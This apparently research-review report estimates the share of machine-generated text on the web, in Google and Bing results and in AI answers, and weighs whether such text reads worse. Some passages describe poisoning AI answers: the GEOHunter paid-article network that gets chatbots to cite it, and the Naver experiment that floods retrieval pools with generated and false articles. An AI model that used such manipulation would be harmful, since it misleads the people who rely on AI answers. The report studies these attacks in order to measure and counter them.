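| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500 or more characters of text, any language | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Open Pangram | No | 10% in July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | No | 35% in July 2026 |
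| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages from newly archived websites | Pangram | No | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | No | 49.9% in early 2026 |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Pangram | No | 9.1% in summer 2025 |

Estimates differ most by whether they cover new pages or everything on the web at one moment. Most of what people published before late 2022 is still online, and hardly any of it is machine-generated. If half of all new pages are generated but new pages make up only 30% of the web, the share for the whole web is about 15%. The figures of 10% and 35% from Bestvater and colleagues can therefore both be right.

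The estimates also depend on whether a study samples websites or articles. Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each website, while Graphite sampled articles, so a site with thousands of articles had thousands of chances to appear. If nine people each run a site with 10 handwritten pages and a spammer runs one with 110 generated pages, only 10% of the sites are generated, but 55% of the pages are. He and Govindan found such publishers running enormous recipe and lifestyle sites. The difference in sampling would explain at least part of the gap between 35% and 50%.

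Counting AI-edited text changes some estimates a lot and others very little. In newspapers, leaving out mixed articles lowers the figure from 9.1% to 5.2%. It would hardly matter for the articles Graphite collected, because Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of them. He and Govindan counted only sites whose prose was mostly generated, excluding those where a model had polished a person's text, and still put the share of sites in 2026 at 20.9%. Visokay and colleagues give one figure for generated and edited text together, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the web a model wrote outright.

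The five studies in the table are not fully independent, because they all used a detector made by Pangram. The company also gave Visokay's team free use of its software and Dolezal's team a research grant, though both teams say it had no say in the research. If Pangram's detectors share a blind spot, it affects all five studies' figures. This makes it less impressive that Bestvater and colleagues and Dolezal's team both arrived at 35%. Their figures also cover different periods, with Bestvater's including pages from the whole time since November 2022 and Dolezal's only those from a few months in 2025.

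### 10% or 24%

The gap between the two estimates for the whole web is wider than it seems. The Pew sample was entirely English, so it is fairer to compare it with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English pages.

Some of this gap comes from short pages. Visokay's team excluded about 42% of the pages in the archive because they had too little text, while Pew's team kept such pages. If none of the excluded pages contained generated text, and English pages were excluded at the same rate as others, 32.8% of the longer pages would be 19% of all pages. Pew's 10% also needs correcting for the detector's errors. With a false positive rate of 1% and the 72% sensitivity that Open Pangram achieved on one standard test, it becomes (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. So it is probably fairest to compare 13% with 19%.

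In a similar calculation for raw flags, Visokay's team estimated that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19% of all English pages. They wrote that this range "brackets" the Pew result, but the Pew result of 10% is below it.

The two teams also used the detector differently. Pew's researchers gave it all the text on each page, probably including menus and other repeated material, while Visokay's removed these first. Each team also chose its own cut-off score. As a result, Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's study and 4.5% in Visokay's. A detector that flags fewer human pages will usually miss more generated ones, so the Pew setting may have a sensitivity well below 72%. If it were 50%, Pew's corrected figure would be 18%, and the gap between the studies would almost disappear. Neither team has measured this, though running both procedures on the same pages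 would be easy.

The ages of pages give another rough check. If 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release are generated and almost no older pages are, a 10% share for the whole web means that a little over a quarter of all pages are new. A 32.8% share means that 94% are new, which is hard to believe when people have been adding pages for over thirty years. Either the 35% is too low or the 32.8% is too high. If the true share among new pages were 50%, as Graphite found for articles, about two-thirds of all pages would have to be new, which is more plausible but still a lot.

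The estimate also depends on how much a detector's error rates change over time. Visokay's team assumed that they shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under this assumption, the team tried 15 versions of the model that let the share of generated pages change over time, and all gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. But when they let the false positive rate drift continuously, in a trial on part of the data, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%. The data could not show which version was right. A rise in flagged pages could mean that more pages are generated, or that the detector has become worse at recognising human writing, perhaps because people have started to write more like the models they use.

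### Growth or a plateau

Graphite found that the machine-generated share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-generated share of all pages began to rise faster at almost the same time. The gradual replacement of older pages can explain some of the difference. Suppose 10 of the 100 pages on a small web are machine-generated. Each year, 20 pages chosen at random disappear and 20 new ones replace them, half of them machine-generated. The number of machine-generated pages rises on average to 18 after one year, 24.4 after two and 29.5 after three, although the machine-generated share of new pages stays at half.

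But the yearly gains in this example shrink, from 8 to 6.4 to 5.1, because more and more of the pages that disappear are generated. A steady generated share of new articles can therefore explain why the total keeps growing, but not why it is growing faster. Growth also sped up in the Pew data, where the flagged share of .com pages rose by 1.7 percentage points between early 2024 and early 2025 and by 3.9 points in the following year.

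Several things might explain it. Most of the growth is on the sites of small businesses and local organisations, and a roofing contractor's list of services is not an article, so Graphite would not have counted it. Such businesses may also have adopted the tools later than commercial publishers. Owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, which would raise the total without adding new articles. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from later adoption or from rewriting.

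The plateau could also be an illusion caused by detectors missing more generated text. If 50% of new articles were generated, and detectors caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the rest, they would flag 49.9% of all new articles. If the true share then rose to 60% while the detectors' sensitivity fell to 82%, they would still flag 49.9%. Graphite's tests on recent models make such a large drop in sensitivity unlikely for unedited text, but it is more plausible for articles that people have edited or run through software designed to avoid detection. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, which reported the plateau, also noted that the line between human and AI writing is less clear than Graphite's chart makes it look.

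Counting the words and punctuation that models favour avoids the need for detectors, but neither count closely follows the amount of generated text, because models' style changes from one version to the next and people pick up some of it. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "tapestry" roughly doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2024 and have stayed about level since. Em dashes were no more common in early 2024 than a year earlier, but nearly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026.

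## How much generated text readers meet in search results and AI answers

Readers could meet far less generated text than the web contains, because search engines leave out some pages and rank others too low for people to find. Generated text is also less common on well-connected sites, which tend to rank higher. Researchers have measured readers' exposure to generated text mainly by looking at the pages that search engines list and that AI answers cite.

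### Judging a whole website

He and Govindan used the detector Binoculars to identify websites whose text was mostly machine-generated. They applied it to whole sites because it is often wrong about a single page. In their tests it recognised only 87% of the pages on sites they had generated. If those mistakes were random, classifying each site by the majority result from 15 sampled pages would miss only about one generated site in 4,500.

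Real mistakes are not random, since a site that is hard to judge on one page is usually hard to judge on the next. The researchers therefore used a more careful procedure:

1. They collected pages from a site and removed menus, footers and other surrounding material.
2. They discarded pages that were not in English, had fewer than 200 tokens, were not mainly prose, or mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the site.
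3. If 15 pages remained, they scored each one with Binoculars and noted the nine scores that divide the range into tenths.
4. They gave those nine numbers to a small program that had learned from sites of known origin to tell the two kinds apart.

Their human-written examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had saved in October 2014. For generated examples, they had eight language models write new text for the pages of 1,172 of those sites, using only a short description of each page. They trained the program on half of the sites, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. In nine trials out of ten, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the generated ones. At those rates, if 5% of sites were mostly generated, about one flag in 44 would be wrong. With one page per site instead of 15, the program missed up to 15.2% of generated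 sites. It rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished a person's text.

### Generated sites in Bing's results

The method classed 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl as mostly generated. The share rose from 2.0% of sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those that first appeared in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% for early 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites and describes new sites, not the whole web that year.

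Researchers entered 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow into Bing between February and August 2025. Together, the top 20 results from each search led to 59,046 sites. Of the 18,169 sites with enough suitable pages to judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-generated. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 for 43.8% of searches and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

Two searches in three returned at least one generated site, but these sites made up a much smaller share of the results. The 2,470 generated sites appeared about 6.1 times each, or roughly 15,000 times. That is 1.5 appearances per search, or about 7.5% of the results if every search returned 20. Almost half of the results came from sites that the program could not judge. If those sites were generated as often as the others, the share would be about 14%.

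Bing ranked the generated sites almost as high as other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11, and showed them about as often. An old web address is not a reliable sign of human writing, since about two-thirds of the generated sites had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some of these had been empty or abandoned, such as HackySackGame.com, which had only a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Most had switched from human writing and then seem to have published faster. The typical generated site with a long record had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, while other sites had 0.7 times as many.

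He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds because Binoculars misses text from recent models. In September 2026 they made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their program recognised none. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The apparent fall after early 2025 may therefore have occurred because site owners adopted models that Binoculars cannot recognise. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages they gave it, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

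The figures also leave out most websites, because only 9% of the Common Crawl sites in the original sample had the 15 suitable pages needed for inclusion. This excludes small sites, such as a plumber's with five pages, so the true share for the whole web could be higher or lower.

Most of the generated sites were commercial. Among those the researchers could still open, 36% were service businesses, 29% were editorial sites such as blogs and guides, 14% were online shops and 10% were affiliate sites. Only 2% belonged to individuals or organisations with nothing to sell, compared with 20% of other sites. Generated sites were also about twice as likely to share an AdSense account with another site (17.3% compared with 8.8%). In 24 of the 85 groups of sites with a shared account or affiliate tag, the owner also had sites that were not mostly generated, so some publishers seem to use models for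 only part of their business.

### Google's results

The best-known figures for Google come from two search-engine optimisation (SEO) companies. One of them, Graphite, published *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, which used the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten categories, collected in June 2025. Graphite ran the English articles through a detector made by Surfer, another SEO company. By this measure, AI had generated 14% of the articles and 7% of those in first place.

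These figures are not corrected for the detector's errors. In Graphite's own tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of generated ones. The usual correction for these errors reduces the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. The share also varied by subject. Articles that the detector rated most likely to be generated made up 4.5% of results on food and 4.7% on news, but 14.1% on productivity and 13.3% on cryptocurrency.

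Graphite found that AI writes about half of new articles but only 14% of the articles that rank in search, and concluded that generated articles do badly there. The comparison is unfair to generated articles because many of the pages that rank well are older than ChatGPT. If 28% of ranking articles were new and half of those were generated, 14% of ranking articles would be generated even if Google treated both kinds alike. Graphite's second test is better evidence. For each search term that returned both kinds, it compared one generated and one human article chosen at random, and the human article tended to rank higher. But human articles may also be older and sit on better-known sites, and the test did not control for either.

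The other company is Ahrefs. *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) used the company's own detector, which estimates the percentage of a page's text that is generated. The largest of its three separate samples, about 150,000 pages, came from the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. In the top three positions, 9.0% of pages were at least 80% generated and another 8.8% were between 50% and 80% generated.

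| Position in Google's results | At least 80% generated | 50–80% generated | Under 50% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 9.5% | 78.8% |

The share of generated pages varies little between search positions, so it hardly matters which positions readers click most. Unless readers can spot and avoid generated pages, between 8% and 12% of the top-ten results they open will be at least 80% generated.

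Law used a second sample, one page from each of about 100,000 sites, to test whether Google stores generated pages in its index at all. Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least generated text and 40% of those with the most.

The third sample, of about 81,000 pages, comes closest to measuring what readers see. It used Google's Search Console, which tells site owners how often their pages appear in results, though an appearance doesn't mean that anyone clicked. Pages that were less than half generated received two to three times as many appearances as the mostly generated pages. If that ratio is an average per page, and is taken as 2.5, the mostly generated pages would account for 18% of appearances, though they made up 36% of the sample. If it compares the groups' totals, much of the difference comes from the groups' sizes, since the group with the least generated text had 28,643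 pages and the group with the most had 15,809.

### Why the search figures differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Engine and date | Detector | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | Sites in the top 20 for how-to searches | Bing, 2025 | Binoculars | 13.6% of the sites they could judge |
| Graphite | English articles on the first two pages of results | Google, June 2025 | Surfer | 14% |
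| Law | Pages in the top three | Google, June 2026 | Ahrefs | 17.8% at least half generated; 9.0% at least 80% |

The 13.6% and 14% figures are similar but measure different things. He and Govindan counted each site once, however often it appeared, and classed a site as generated only if most of its prose was. Graphite counted articles, so a generated article on a mostly human-written site would count. He and Govindan also searched for wikiHow titles, the kind of query that mass-produced guides are written to match, while Graphite's ten categories included news and food, where it found few generated articles.

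The engines may differ too. Bing ranked generated sites almost as high as other sites, whereas Graphite found a clear difference in Google. That fits the study of product reviews from 2022 and 2023, in which Google returned fewer affiliate pages than Bing. Detection is also uncertain, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models and Law gives no error rates for the Ahrefs detector. The Ahrefs detector rated the average first-ranked page as 27% generated, which could reflect widespread AI editing or false positives.

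Graphite's clients pay for help in outranking cheap pages, and Ahrefs sells the detector that Law used. Both found, with similar numbers, that generated pages can rank but do somewhat worse than others. Graphite concludes that AI content does not perform in search, while Ahrefs concludes that Google does not punish it. Law thinks the usual reason for the weaker results is poorer quality, though he points out that sites relying on AI tend to be newer and less established.

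These results give only modest support to the view that filters limit how much poor text readers see. If about a third of English pages contain generated or AI-edited text, as Visokay and colleagues estimated, the share in Google's results is perhaps half that of the web. If the web's true share is closer to the 13% that the Pew data suggest, the two shares are about the same, and Google's ranking filters out very little. The trend gives slightly more support. Graphite found a 12% share in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so generated pages had not taken over the results, although it used a different detector each time.

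### What happens when generated pages feed AI answers

AI answers add a step between the page and the reader, in which a program selects the pages to draw on and cite. Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the answer engine Perplexity were machine-generated, a slightly higher share than in Google's results. The figure is about 14% after the same correction for errors.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the search company Naver tested what would happen if the share of generated text grew. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a public collection and saved ten pages that Google returned for each. They then had a small, cheap model act as an SEO specialist and write 20 new articles per question, each blending several of the saved pages. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, raising the generated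 share of the pool from zero to two-thirds. After each round, they picked the top ten pages in two ways, with a standard word-counting formula and with a language model, and had a model answer the question from them.

| Generated share of the pool | Share of top ten (word counting) | Share of top ten (language model) | Share of cited pages (word counting) | Share of cited pages (language model) |
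|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 56% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 82% |

Generated pages were over-represented at every level. The first row is more extreme than it looks because the pool held only five generated pages for each question at that level, and between four and five of them made the top ten.

Answer accuracy changed little with word counting, from 68.2% to 67.7%, and rose with the language model, from 68.4% to 70.2%. A more capable model judged 67% of the generated pages to contain the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages from Google. Yu and colleagues worry about a loss of variety that accuracy scores do not measure. An answer that cites five pages seems to have five sources, but if all five are blends of the same originals, a mistake in one original can turn up in several of them.

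In a second version, the researchers had the model write fluent articles with false names and figures. With the word-counting formula, these articles took 24% of the top ten places when half the pool was false and 19% when two-thirds was. Ranking with the language model kept nearly all of them out. Even with word counting, the model that wrote the answers almost never cited the false articles, and accuracy fell only to 65.6%.

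The experiment is artificial in ways that favour the generated pages. The model that wrote them was given the top-ranking pages and told to include those pages' rarest keywords, and the ranking programs used only the text. On the real web, a new page has no links, click history or reputation, and a spam filter may remove it. The experiment therefore shows what a search engine would do if it ranked pages by their text alone. The same small model also wrote the articles, did the ranking in one of the two set-ups and composed the answers. Yu and colleagues say the effect needs to be tested on the live web.

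### Pages written for AI answers to cite

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping pages so that AI answers will cite them. It differs from generating text, since a person can optimise a page by hand and a generated page may not be optimised.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for pages optimised for AI answers. Ordinary AI-text detectors failed at this task because they mostly recognised AI writing rather than optimisation. Pangram, for example, flagged unoptimised pages 77 percentage points more often when a model had written them. The researchers therefore used pairs of pages to train their detector to raise its score when a page was optimised and keep it about the same when a model only polished the page. In a test on 281 optimised pages and 281 ordinary ones, it caught 89% of the optimised pages and wrongly flagged three of the others.

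They then ran it on pages that Google Search and Google's Gemini model had returned for 1,000 real queries. The program flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages they could read. The share was 8.1% for Google Search and 9.1% for Gemini, and the gap was 1.4 percentage points when every query had equal weight. The program flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages and 11 of the 54 Amazon pages.

The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% of those last modified in 2025 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Only a fifth of the pages gave a modification date, though, and the growth of ordinary AI writing could account for some of the rise. Even after the special training, the detector's false positive rate was about 11 points higher for AI-written pages than for human-written ones. If the AI-written share had grown by 40 points over those two years, false flags alone would have added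 about 4 points of the 9-point rise.

Chu and colleagues also checked the links on the flagged pages. They rated 69% as hard to verify, mostly because the linked source had little editorial control. The share was 74% for pages that Gemini returned and 46% for those from Google Search. The rating measures the source's accountability, not whether the claim is true.

*GEOHunter* traced one commercial operation from its writers to AI answers. The researchers paid a Chinese marketing firm to promote a company that did not exist. Starting from the two accounts that published the articles, they searched for the firm's other clients and found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They studied 1,985 of these in detail and counted 466,357 promotional articles. The accounts had news-style or expert names but hardly any readers. On the video platform Bilibili, which also hosts articles, the median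 account had nine followers. Ranked lists of products grew from 16% of the articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, ten shopping questions of the kind these articles target. For the nine questions about product categories, 4.5% of the cited pages came directly from the network's accounts. The share was 7.2% counting apparent copies on other sites, and 20% counting every page that named the client, though some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network most, with 18% to 38% of its citations. The researchers could link ChatGPT's citations to the network only under the broadest definition, which included every page that named the client.

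One client, a bicycle maker, had paid for articles that ranked it first among "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named a long-established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

In a separate set of 14 questions, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. Clients who paid for more articles were not named more often, so the articles may not have caused the mentions. The researchers chose questions that the network was already targeting, so the 20% figure does not represent AI answers in general. The study shows that text almost nobody reads directly can still reach the public through an assistant, but it does not establish how much of that text was machine-generated.

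### Google's enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Google enforces its spam rules partly through spam updates, which change its automatic filters. The August 2025 update ran from 26 August to 22 September and, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), contained nothing specifically new. The updates came closer together in 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the first of the year began on 24 March. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) dates the second to 24–26 June, and Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) dates the next to 18–21 August. These three updates started 92 and 55 days apart, and PPC Land's Luis Rijo later put the cycle at 37 days.

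Google says little about what each update removes. Its notice for the June update gives only the dates and the scope, which is all countries and languages. In 2011, by contrast, Google published the share of searches that Panda affected. Montti (2026) reports in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* that site owners and marketers said the August 2026 update hit mass-generated pages.

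According to PPC Land, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The clarification added no new rules. Google's guide for site owners now warns that making many pages mainly to influence AI answers counts as scaled content abuse. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why such manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

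In December 2026 Google described changes to Discover, the feed of articles it shows people who have not searched for anything. A year earlier it had said that Discover had "minimal alignment" with search ranking. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*, reports that, according to a slide from an event in Zurich, Discover now uses signals from Search that "precisely target" AI slop. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, adds that an eligibility check filters out pages that are low-quality or break the rules. These changes could considerably affect how much slop readers see, because readers of a feed do not choose the subject and have no list of alternatives to compare. Google has not said how much slop Discover contained before the changes or contains now.

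The clearest measured change is in how often Google's AI Overviews cite "best of" lists in which a company ranks its own product first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a study by the search consultant Lily Ray in which AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less than before. Of the answers that did cite one, 83% left out the company that had written it, so a company can be cited without being recommended. Google may have caused the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in how it composes its answers.

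In Law's Search Console sample, heavily generated pages had no sudden fall in search appearances between June 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes at least two spam updates. By contrast, consultants including Ray have published many examples of sites that grew quickly on generated pages and then collapsed. Law used only pages that were still online, so his sample may be missing the worst collapses.

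Google's search advocate John Mueller said in October 2026 that its systems would eventually catch up with low-effort tactics, according to Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*. Spammers also adapt. After a Chinese television programme exposed paid rankings in March 2026, the share of ranking titles on the *GEOHunter* network's main Bilibili accounts fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, while titles phrased as shoppers' questions became more common. *GEOHunter* recommends looking for accounts that copy one another's titles and post about the same client on the same day, because those habits persisted when the wording changed. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, similarly reports Google research suggesting that filters which judge only a page's content may no longer be enough.

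### What readers actually open

These studies describe the pages that search engines and assistants offered, mostly in response to questions researchers chose. None of them uses readers' browsing records. The missing evidence is a log of the pages a representative group of people opened, how they reached each page, how long they stayed, and the text of the page at the time.

People also reach pages through bookmarks, newsletters, social media and feeds, so the share of generated text in search results may be a poor guide to the share in everything a person reads. Suppose a woman opens 20 pages a week. Fourteen are on sites she visits regularly, where 2% of the text is generated. Four come from searches, where the share is 14%, and two come from a feed, where it is 30%. Overall, about 7% of what she opens is generated. If the search figure were twice as high, the total would rise only to 10%.

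AI answers would change the total much more, because the answer is generated text even if people wrote every page it cites. If the same woman read an AI answer for each of her four searches instead of opening a page, about 24% of the items she read would be generated. The studies of search results leave these answers out, and the studies of AI answers count only the sources those answers cite.

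## Whether generated text is worse to read

A text can be worse than another because it gets facts wrong, uses many words to say little, or is dull or confusing. It can also be acceptable alone but nearly the same as thousands of others. Generated text may be good in one way and bad in another, since a model that rarely makes a grammatical mistake may still invent a quotation. Estimates of how much generated text there is don't show whether it is worse to read than human writing, because people write bad pages too.

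### Slop as a list of faults

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a general complaint into a list of faults. They asked 19 people with expertise in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define slop and describe its features. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes.

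| Theme | Fault | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Irrelevant material | 9 |
| Information utility | Little substance for the length | 5 |
| Information quality | False or invented statements | 7 |
| Information quality | Bias | 2 |
| Style quality | Repetition | 7 |
| Style quality | Poor organisation | 6 |
| Style quality | Wordiness | 5 |
| Style quality | Unnatural language | 4 |
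| Style quality | Unsuitable tone | 3 |
| Style quality | Formulaic sentences | 2 |
| Style quality | Needlessly complex words | 1 |

The researchers then hired professional copy-editors to look for these faults in news articles, some written by people and some by models, and in short generated answers to search queries. Each editor judged whether the whole text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. Three editors did most of the annotation, and all three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

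The editors largely agreed on which passages were faulty. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with a passage that another had marked, depending on the pair. But they agreed on which texts were slop little more often than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. The editors called about 36% of the articles slop. Two people who each picked 36% at random would agree on about 54% of the articles, mostly because neither had picked them.

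The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the overlap figures don't correct for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will sometimes mark the same sentence by luck. The editors also agreed somewhat more about news articles than about the whole collection. Still, the most likely explanation is that they saw similar faults and had different limits. If an article has four weak passages, an editor whose limit is three will call it slop and one whose limit is six will not, even if they agree about every passage. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be called slop (a correlation of 0.63), so the label was not arbitrary.

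The faults that best predicted whether a text was labelled slop also depended on what the text was for. In news articles, they included irrelevance, thin content, poor organisation and the wrong tone. In short answers, they were factual errors and bad structure.

Any estimate of how much of the web is slop therefore depends heavily on who labelled the texts. Kommers and colleagues describe the concept as still at a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" stage, and the three editors disagreed about which texts were slop. Software cannot yet settle such disagreements. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the editors' own guide, it labelled 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and its labels matched theirs no better than chance. Claims about a single fault, such as invented quotations, are easier to check.

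Measuring writing quality seems to work better when texts share a form and reviewers have already rated them. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measured recurring patterns across whole scientific papers. Among human-written papers, those with more of these patterns tended to get lower reviewer ratings, including for soundness. Web pages vary much more, and nobody reviews most of them.

### Six beliefs about the web

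Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of generated text, using the same archived websites from which they estimated that about 35% of new sites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. For each belief, they chose something to measure and calculated how it correlated, month by month, with the amount of generated or AI-assisted text in the sample. They accepted results with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would have a probability of less than 5% if the two were unrelated. They also surveyed 853 US adults, with about 300 people answering on each belief.

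| Belief | What the researchers measured | Correlation | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints are narrowing | Similarity of content between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Factual errors are more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
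| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Pages are longer and say less | How much a program can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Three-character sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The data supported the first two beliefs but gave no significant support to the others, including the most popular one, that individual styles are disappearing. (The 75.1% for errors is probably a misprint, because the published percentages for agree, disagree and neutral add up to 110%. If the other two are right, 65.1% agreed.) Among those who took a side, 88.3% of people who seldom used AI agreed with these beliefs, compared with 76.2% of regular users.

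Most of the negative results are weak evidence, because the measures could easily have missed a real effect. In the check on errors, fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, which comes to at most 38 claims a month over 33 months. Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written sites were false and 10% on generated ones. As the generated share rose from zero to 35%, the average number of false claims among 38 would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, while chance would often move the count by one or two. The expected correlation would be about 0.13, but with 33 months it must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. So the study would probably have missed an error rate twice as high on generated sites. It also counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it, which is hard to do for an invented detail about an obscure subject.

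The measure of padding has a different problem. Compression programs save space by replacing repeated strings of characters with references to earlier ones, so they detect repetition. A bus timetable compresses well although it is full of information. A paragraph of varied clichés compresses less well although it tells the reader nothing. The measure also ignores length, which is half of the belief. (The paper defines the compression ratio in two opposite ways, but for a correlation so close to zero the direction hardly matters.)

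The link count is a poor measure of sourcing, since it seems to include every link in the body of a page. An affiliate page with 30 links to a shop would look well sourced.

The style measure compares short sequences of characters, such as "ing" and "the", in the first 2,000 characters of each page. These sequences depend on a page's subject as well as its style, and they would barely change if every writer adopted the same sentence patterns. With 33 months of data, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Other evidence suggests that machine-generated text has several recognisable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest models can often name the company whose model wrote a text. In their explanations, these models associate Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotes.

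The two positive results also need some care. Anything that changed steadily on the web between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the rise of generated text, whether or not generated text caused it. A direct comparison of sites is more informative. Sites that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted scored 0.070 for similarity to one another, and other sites scored 0.053. The first score is 33% higher, but identical pages would score 1, so two random pages in either group have little in common. Similarity is also an imprecise measure of how narrow the range of views is, since two gardening pages that give opposite advice about moss would score as similar.

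The difference in tone was larger, with average scores of 0.70 for generated or assisted sites and 0.34 for the others. The program that scored tone was trained on tweets and read only the first 500 characters of each page, where a business often welcomes its customers. Generated sites more often have something to sell, as He and Govindan found, and such pages would be cheerful whoever wrote them. Dolezal and colleagues did not match generated sites with handwritten sites of the same kind, such as one plumber's site with another's.

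### Which text readers prefer

Researchers can avoid defining quality by asking readers to choose between two texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of each author's work.

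In a second round, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers then chose the better written of two passages, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. In a separate task, they chose the passage closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

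The published results are odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For writing quality in the first round, the expert readers' odds ratio was 0.13. It compares the odds of choosing the generated passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If experts choose the generated passage 27% of the time, those odds are about 0.36 and 2.77, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.13. The same conversion gives these shares:

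| Generated passages | Question | Chosen by expert readers | Chosen by general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| From instructions and samples | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| From a model trained on the author's books | Better written | 58% | 70% |
| From a model trained on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

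Experts clearly preferred human writing until the models were trained on an author's books, while general readers slightly preferred the generated passages even before that training. The training also removed most of the usual signs of machine writing. Pangram's detector identified 97% of the generated passages as machine-written before the training and 3% after it.

General readers' choices are weaker evidence of quality than the percentages suggest, because these readers hardly agreed with one another. In the first round, their agreement about quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance. The second round used only 30 generated passages. The task was also imitation, which may suit a model better than a writer with her own style. Interviews reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) suggest that the experts took the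 result seriously, since finding that they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste.

Large public tests have had similar results. More than 86,000 readers took a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the generated passages. A forum post, *Problems with AI prose*, explains that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these as its own versions of passages by famous authors. The original passages already supplied the scenes and events, so the quiz tested how well a model can reword good writing.

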